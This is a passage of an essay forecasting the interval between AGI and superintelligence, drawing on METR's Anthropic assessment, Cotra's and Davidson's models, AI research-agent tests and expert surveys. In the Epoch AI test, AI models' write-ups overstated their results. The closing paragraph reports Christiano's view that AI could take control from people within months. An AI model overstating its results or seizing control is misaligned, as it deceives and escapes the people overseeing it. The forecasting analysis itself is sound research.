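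An AGI would by definition know roughly what these experts know, so it could build such tasks itself. Those tasks should be enough to spread expert-level skill widely, but perhaps not to go far beyond it. If the best negotiators can't say which of two excellent strategies is better, they can't write a grading rule that teaches an AI to surpass them. Reed and Patel therefore disagree largely about whether an AI that becomes superhuman at tasks with checkable answers can apply what it learned to other tasks. Patel's examples show that this happens to some extent, but none involves an AI far surpassing people at something nobody can score.

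### Experiments in the physical world

Some feedback takes years to arrive. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however clever its designer is. An AI could run a thousand trials at once, but if it needed the results of each round to design the next, it could finish only two rounds in a decade.

The same applies to the hardware AI runs on. Thorstad says that better hardware requires mining materials, building factories and equipment, and generating large amounts of energy. Any of these could become faster, but he thinks it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

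Slow experiments would limit what a superintelligence could achieve more than they would delay its arrival. People have to wait for clinical trials too, so an AI could be far better than the best doctors at designing trials before any of its own had finished. AI research happens mostly on computers. The interval would be much longer only if superintelligence needed a great deal of new hardware, or if AI had to practise in the physical world to become far better than people at planning and judgement.

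### Hanson's side of the debate with Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few deep insights, start improving itself and quickly surpass the rest of the world. Hanson answered that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by many people, who trade with and copy one another. He thought a mind's power came mainly from a great deal of knowledge and many specialised tools, which take a long time to accumulate. A clever new design wouldn't replace these, so he expected that no project would get very far ahead.

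Yudkowsky later wrote up his side more formally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an AI can improve by using its greater intelligence to improve itself. Hanson's view implies that one project working alone would get poor returns, because it would lack most of the improvements that everyone else was making.

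Language models have borne out some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky each expected. They became capable by absorbing enormous amounts of human knowledge, which supports Hanson, as does Patel's finding that data contributed more than model design. But one general design now handles tasks that used to need separate programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The industry's structure also falls between their predictions. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) sees two or three companies consolidating into an oligopoly, though he doesn't expect self-improvement to cause a fast takeoff.

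Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one project would pull ahead, and gives much less reason to expect a long interval. In 2008 he suggested that machine intelligence might make the world economy double every few weeks, instead of about every 15 years. If the whole industry improves together, superintelligence could still follow AGI quickly, and several companies would have it at about the same time.

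### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad argues that a period of accelerating growth is poor evidence that the acceleration will last. Thorstad's example is a curve that researchers fitted in 1960 to the accelerating growth of the world's population. The curve reached infinity in 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion. In one of Bostrom's models, AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, especially since research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

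Thorstad finds the evidence weak. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this describes only one moment, early in the history of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer, so the example may be weak evidence about intelligence in general. Bostrom suggested that a computer copy of a human brain would be easy to improve at first. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence.

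His most interesting argument is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reserve modelling, exponential growth in computation has produced at best linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

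Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR has since published one, the length of tasks that AI can complete. This weakens his claim that no plausible measure grows exponentially, though it isn't clear that completing a task twice as long takes twice the intelligence.

Linear gains can also be enough to reach superintelligence. Grace estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 rating points to a chess program. If hardware grew tenfold a year (about 3.3 doublings), a program would gain 100 to 200 points a year, and one level with the world champion would be 400 points ahead in two to four years. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent within months, but superintelligence may not require a gain that large or that fast.

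### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this estimate on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who got a less pessimistic result from it.

Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. Tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about seven points. Over the past few years, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while companies have tripled their research effort. For the loop to sustain itself without more staff or chips, a seven-point improvement must therefore triple research productivity, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Cunningham and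 colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure has been rising.

By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop has about 60% of the necessary strength, but by Naam's it has only 10 to 20%. Neither estimate is reliable. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs a rough calculation from very uncertain data, and Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

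In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also thinks that companies get little research out of their extra AI. He points out that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. We would expect this if computing power limited the number of experiments. But the experiments might also have become better, so AI may have helped more than these figures suggest. He also argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, widely attributed to a large group of agents, may be a counterexample, though nobody has shown that a few agents with more time would have failed.

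In September, Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which weakens this part of his case, although outsiders can't check most of the data behind the estimate. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI had accelerated, but that each unit of progress cost more than the last.

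The interval could be short even if the loop can't sustain itself. The 15% threshold applies only if staff and computing power stop growing, and both are now growing quickly. Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". He rejects a sudden explosion in the near future but doesn't rule out superintelligence after some years of ordinary progress.

### Delay, a permanent stop and deliberate slowing

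A weak loop slows progress without stopping it. If the exponent p in the growth equation is 0.8, efficiency eventually grows with the fifth power of time, so doubling the time multiplies it by about 32. A shortage of chips has a similar effect, as long as researchers can still run some experiments. These obstacles could stretch the interval to years, or to decades if superintelligence is very far from AGI, but they wouldn't make superintelligence impossible.

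Progress would stop permanently only if AI hit a ceiling, such as the physical limits of its hardware and the best possible algorithms, or a component that nobody can improve. There is no good evidence that any such ceiling lies just above human level. A lack of feedback to learn from seems more likely to stop AI short of superintelligence, because AI could then remain only about as good as people at many important tasks, however fast its chips became. This would last only until someone found another way to teach it those skills.

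Companies or governments could also slow AI down on purpose. Smith writes that much of the discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or pause progress. A rule that developers must wait six months before using each new model to build the next would add two and a half years to an interval of five generations. Unlike a chip shortage, the rule would work only while developers followed it, and any leading developer that ignored it could move ahead. Commercial incentives currently favour speed. In his introduction to Naam's September essay, Smith reproduces a report that OpenAI ranks AI's ability to do AI research above making models that sell.

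## What has been measured while AI does part of AI research

AI already does a good deal of the work in AI research, and the most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure how much it helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data.

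### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

We can roughly convert this into effective compute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that replots METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points on Epoch's index. If Anthropic's points are equivalent to Epoch's, effective compute used to grow about 11-fold a year, which is close to other estimates. It would now be growing nearly 100-fold a year.

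The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the same scores in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison misleading. METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled but wouldn't be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

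The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone would fit a single jump in ability when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same pace of progress before and after. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. But dprkay finds that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The difference matters for a forecast because a jump might not happen again, but a faster pace could continue.

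METR guesses that AI causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague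 reviewed that person's work. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, but the claim that AI is the main cause rests largely on METR's judgement.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below double, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but based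 this on what it expected from future models.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI research, it must be making each researcher perhaps ten times as productive.

She starts from the fact that effective compute depends on both training computation and algorithms. If training computation is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to account for the whole speed-up. Let s be the share of progress that came from algorithms before the speed-up, and m the factor by which algorithmic progress has to accelerate. To double the overall pace,

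s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

If algorithms provided half of the earlier progress, they now have to be improving three times as fast. If they provided two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the speed-up may be smaller than METR's estimate or partly due to something other than AI. For example, if AI has raised the overall pace to only 1.8 times its earlier rate, and algorithms provided half of the earlier progress, the factor is 2.6.

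Next she works out how much more labour this would take, on the assumption that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If only labour has increased, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

This step depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. The table uses the formula for the elasticity of substitution, σ, with labour and computing power starting out equally important.

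| σ | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

If AI's labour did double or triple the rate of algorithmic progress, the bottom row can't be right. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise concludes that METR's result rules out the strongest claims about chips as a bottleneck, because labour has accelerated and computing power hasn't. Weaker versions remain possible. For example, if σ is 0.5 and computing power starts with a weight of a tenth, a little under four times as much labour would triple the rate, and the ceiling would be ten times the original rate. Davidson has always considered a bottleneck that takes effect later, as in this example, more plausible.

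Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress now uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and the extra progress has already made the next improvement 25% harder to find, research effort has to be about 3.1 times as large and labour about ten times as large. If the next improvement is 50% harder to find, labour has to be 14 times as large.

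Cotra says her figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be much higher or lower. She compares the speed-up to one researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to ten researchers, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have got the same speed-up by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### What companies count

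AI companies publish their own figures for how much of their research AI does, but they count different things. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development led by its model Claude rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. The company published the 26% figure in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, though this leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead. Even then, researchers would have to do the other 74% about 7.4 times as fast as before to be ten times as fast overall. That seems high given that, by METR's account, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.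 Cotra's figure could still be right if AI lets researchers do valuable work they would never have had time for.

The rise from 1% to 26% is also hard to extrapolate. A straight line through the two points reaches 51% after another half-year. An S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of AI-led work to other work keeps growing at the same rate, reaches 92% by then.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) argued in a July note that either AI has made coding much faster but extra code isn't worth much, or the gain in speed is smaller and extra code is worth a lot. If coding were much faster and extra code were very valuable, engineers would have produced even more than eight times as much,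 and if neither were true, they would have produced less. If extra code isn't worth much, coding would have to be at least 23 times as fast, and researchers would spend most of the time they saved on other work that AI speeds up less.

OpenAI has reported that the number of tokens its AI produces per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder. Tokens measure AI use rather than research progress, since a researcher can use many of them by running ten agents on a bad idea. More concretely, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, handled much of the later training of the smaller Luna, which OpenAI said saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI left this example out of the models' 81-page safety document, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In that document, OpenAI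 concluded that none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Cotra finds it encouraging that Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold, close to her estimate. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had sped them up. In February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably helping programmers more than it had in that trial, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. This was because it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

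In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. People who work faster also take on tasks that weren't worth doing before, so a gain in speed usually overstates the gain in value. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February survey of its own staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Twelvefold gains are possible, since Anthropic's staff use better models than most people in METR's survey did, but these reports add little support to Cotra's calculation.

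### AI working on its own research

Anthropic's figures describe people and AI working together. When researchers have asked AI to do a whole project, the results have been much worse.

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI to learn from its own earlier mistakes, and the models in the main test had never seen it. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

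This test sets a high standard, because journals and conferences mostly publish attempts that worked, and many human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to invent anything as good. It also covers only one method, which is a very small sample. But if AI could already do AI research as well as the best people, it should have come much closer to matching that method.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the answers as if reviewing for a leading conference. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of AI use per project and extra money for experiments. They could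 search the web but couldn't find the answers there.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, though the literature reviews impressed them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but rejected the most ambitious ones after small, inadequate tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

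The agents also made poor use of criticism, adding caveats to their conclusions instead of changing the research. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the authors later found. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so this test doesn't show whether the tool would have recognised a good one.

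The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. Still, the low scores and the agents' own reviews make it unlikely that bias explains the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Models have improved since then, so the results are somewhat out of date.

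AI does better when it has a numerical score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as training a small language model faster. In a test by Prime Intellect, an AI company, models had to improve a score without internet access. The best models chose better experiments and read noisy results more carefully than the others, but none found a fundamentally new method.

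These failures are compatible with METR's result. A researcher who chooses the question, notices when an approach has failed and leaves the engineering to AI could work much faster, even if the AI would fail alone. Much of the work at AI companies may also be improving a known score, which AI does well, though Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work is of this kind.

### From partial automation to the interval

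Faster progress now mainly brings AGI closer. Davidson therefore takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until AI reached superintelligence, which he says "still could go either way".

He divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. He has changed his mind less about the other two links. Chips could still limit research later, and some recent progress may have come from a run of easy gains in later-stage training.

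Cotra's estimate allows a rough check on the whole loop. Naam's calculation, adapted from Cunningham and colleagues, implies that each point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself without more staff or chips. Suppose that over the past year AI went from giving researchers almost no help to multiplying their labour tenfold, while Anthropic's score rose by 29 points. Labour productivity would then have risen by only about 8% a point, and overall research productivity by less, since research also depends on chips. So even a tenfold gain in labour may not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. However, the gain per point could be rising, which an average over the year would hide.

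The failures in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AGI has not arrived, but they give little reason to expect a long interval between AGI and superintelligence. By definition, an AGI could choose questions and abandon bad ideas about as well as capable people, and these skills might suddenly speed up research. If AI already does the engineering almost instantly, and then makes the remaining human judgement ten times as fast, research becomes about ten times as fast again. Measurements from before AGI would then greatly underestimate the pace after it. They could instead overestimate it if companies use up the easiest ideas before AGI arrives and then run short of chips for experiments.

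METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them matches progress in the wider world. An AI could start improving twice as fast at mathematics and programming without improving any faster at negotiating or running a company. The rate of progress on the slowest-improving important skill would be more informative, but nobody has measured it. A rate of progress also doesn't show how far superintelligence is from AGI.

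The pace of AI progress may become harder to measure as AGI approaches. METR warns that AI already does so well on many of Anthropic's tests that they leave little room for higher scores. To measure progress beyond AGI, researchers would need tasks too hard for most people and some way to grade the answers.

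## Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence

Most well-known AI forecasts estimate when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, not how long superintelligence would take to follow. A forecaster's date for AGI may say little about how long they expect that interval to be. Davidson's 2023 model put AGI in about 2043, but he expected superintelligence less than a year later. Someone else might expect AGI next year and superintelligence in 2060.

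### Surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. The survey asked them to assume that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely it was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median estimates were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

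These figures depend heavily on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people at two conferences on AGI, and their median answers were 15% and 90%. Only 29 came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and their median answers were 5% and 50%. About two thirds of all the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 280 of them answered a similar question in autumn 2023, and their median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years and a 60% chance within 30. In 2016 the medians were 10% and 50%. Mainstream AI researchers therefore gave much the same answer in 2016 and 2023, and Müller and Bostrom's higher figure for 30 years probably reflects their sample.

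The surveys don't give a median interval, but we can estimate one by interpolating between the probabilities for 2 and 30 years. Linear interpolation gives a median of about 19 years for Müller and Bostrom's respondents and 24 years for the 2023 group. A lognormal curve, which rises faster in the early years, gives about 12 and 19 years, respectively.

The wording of the 2023 question makes the answers hard to interpret. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, gives the full question. It covers the period from when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is already above AGI, to when they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper" than people at all professions. Under that wording, a large fall in price alone would be enough. Tadepalli estimates that the computation AI needs for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a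 year, and that computation itself gets about 1.5 times cheaper. Together, these would cut the price about 14-fold in two years. Respondents who gave the change only a 10% chance of happening in that time were presumably thinking about capability.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years, and the combined answers reached 50% after 34 years. When they asked others for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, the answer was 17 years away. They asked about superintelligence only in the first form. The second might have produced a much shorter interval, though nobody knows which form is more accurate.

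Other respondents estimated the chance that AI would make technology advance dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. Their medians were 20% within 2 years of the same starting point and 80% within 30 years, higher than the figures for vastly better AI. The two sets of answers could be consistent, since a huge number of AIs at about human level might speed up technology without any of them being far better than people. But the difference may also mean that few respondents had thought about the subject for long. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the answers about superintelligence didn't change.

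Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023 their respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three years.

### A forecasting site

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, a user called casens (2021) asked how many months would separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI. Users can update their answers at any time, and the median fell from 42 months in late 2024 to 33 months in late 2025 and 28 months in 2026, when 357 people had answered. The middle half of the combined forecast in 2026 still ran from 8 months to almost ten years.

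"Weak" AGI is a lower standard than AGI as defined here. Metaculus users expected the first weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first general AI in November 2030. Adding 28 months to the first date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. Different people answered each question, and medians can't simply be added, but much of the 28 months clearly falls before AGI as defined here. The forecast also depends on the type of superintelligence used as the end point. In late 2025, the median time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, was 22 months, ten months less than for superintelligent AI in general.

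### Davidson's compute-based model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates time by dividing a distance in effective compute by the average speed of progress. It mainly covers the period before AGI, from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work (weighted by economic value) to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that this advance would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

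In a simple version of the calculation, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. Adding more realistic bottlenecks lengthened this to 12 years, and adding AI's help with research shortened it to five. When Davidson varied all the assumptions at once, the median was about three years. A tenth of the results were below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

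Davidson thinks the distance might be short partly because of a comparison between human and chimpanzee brains. His companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, notes that people have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do even 20% of human work. Making an AI model three times as large, and training it on three times as much data, takes only about ten times the computation. But Davidson adds that such comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale. If AI's abilities are very uneven, it might automate 20% of work long before it could do the rest.

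He studied the step from AGI to superintelligence much less closely. His best guess was that it would take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. Algorithms were doubling in efficiency about once a year, and he expected AGI to increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, algorithms would become about a thousand times as efficient in the first year. But if researchers duplicated so much work that the pace rose only with the square root of their number, the pace would roughly triple, and algorithms would become about nine times as efficient. Davidson's guess is therefore right only if superintelligence is a short distance beyond AGI or effort grows far more than tenfold. He may well have expected effort to grow that much, given how many copies of an AGI a company could run.

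### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a more detailed model in December 2025, to replace the simpler calculations behind AI 2027. It divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The model extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, until AI reaches the length that the user thinks would make it an Automated Coder.
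2. **Automating research taste.** AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researchers and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI does all the research and improves itself, either until it becomes superintelligent or until progress slows down for lack of computing power.

Research taste matters so much because chips limit how many experiments a company can run. Once AI writes all the code, the company can set up experiments faster than it can run them, so further improvements in coding add little, but choosing better experiments still helps. The model assumes that a researcher better than 99.9% of the others gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and that AI's taste keeps improving as effective compute grows.

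Whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate depends on how quickly research gets harder. With the central settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, AI's taste doubles each time effective compute doubles about four times. Over those four doublings, research becomes about 2.4 times as hard. Researchers with twice the taste make up for only part of that, so the next doubling takes

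2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2 times as long

Progress from taste alone would therefore slow down. But these settings are very uncertain, and in 38% of Lifland's simulations the doublings get faster. Growth in computing power also speeds up progress, so superintelligence can arrive fairly soon even in the other simulations.

In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives about five years after the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median is two years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's is one and a half. Lifland thinks the model is too slow because it leaves out how AI would help design and make chips and how it would affect the rest of the economy. He also thinks that researchers with plenty of AI labour would move to projects that need fewer chips. These reasons are sensible, but much of the difference between five years and two therefore comes from judgement. Kokotajlo said in December that he trusted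 the model less for takeoff speed than for arrival dates.

Both medians measure time from the arrival of the Automated Coder, which would probably come before AGI. If it does, the time from AGI to superintelligence would be less than two years, perhaps much less.

### The human range as a ruler

The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. To pass the project's practical test, an AI would have to reach this standard in 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company.

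This definition gives a precise meaning to "far better than the best people", but it makes the length of the interval depend on how much people differ in skill. Suppose the median chess professional has a rating of 2,500. Carlsen's record of 2,882 is 382 points higher, so a superintelligent program would have to be twice that, or 764 points, above his record. Programs gained 47 points a year after passing the best human, so at that rate they would take about 16 years to get there from Carlsen's level. If the median were 2,000, it would take about 38 years, even with the same programs improving at the same rate.

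The project takes its median from everyone who sits the SAT, the American university entrance test, and imagines that they had all trained for the profession. This median is probably lower than the median among people who actually chose the profession, which would make the definition of superintelligence more demanding.

If AI improves at a steady rate on this scale, going from the best human to superintelligence takes exactly twice as long as going from the median professional to the best human. An AI that took a year to go from matching the median professional mathematician to matching the best would be superintelligent at mathematics two years later. How fast machines have crossed the human range in the past is therefore directly relevant to the forecast, and the model's estimate of how quickly AI's research taste would improve is based on such data.

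Research taste shows how far the ruler extends beyond any evidence. If a top researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median, and each further step of the same size multiplies taste by 3.7 again, a superintelligent researcher would be

3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 ≈ 51 times

as good as the median and about 14 times as good as the best. A small survey with 12 responses suggests that taste does rise in roughly this way between the median researcher and the top. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues, because no person is anywhere near that good.

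### What changed in 2026

For most of 2026, the AI Futures Project's revisions were about when takeoff would start. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. If that continued, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. They later raised their estimate to about 75%, which would lengthen a one-year takeoff to 16 months.

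In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's newer measurements showed faster progress, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder from coding tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their dates only slightly.

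Lifland and colleagues then changed their minds much more in response to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In November, they calculated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. Now all of them think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

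Lifland and colleagues reached this conclusion by several methods. Extrapolating the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extrapolating how much AI company staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the AI Futures Model and keeping only the simulations in which AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold. This last result deserves the least trust because it relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the team hasn't yet worked out why the model was wrong.

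All these methods forecast the automation of AI research, and are of little help in estimating how long superintelligence would take after AGI. But the same forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which implies that it could follow a Superhuman AI Researcher within months. They also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

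Christiano also made new predictions after METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, he expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until they are much better at keeping AI safe and secure. These views are compatible with the slow takeoff he is known for predicting, because he argued in 2018 that AI would speed up its own development before AGI arrived, which is what METR's report describes. His new forecast doesn't give the length of the interval between AGI and superintelligence, because it is about a possible loss of control, which might happen before superintelligence.

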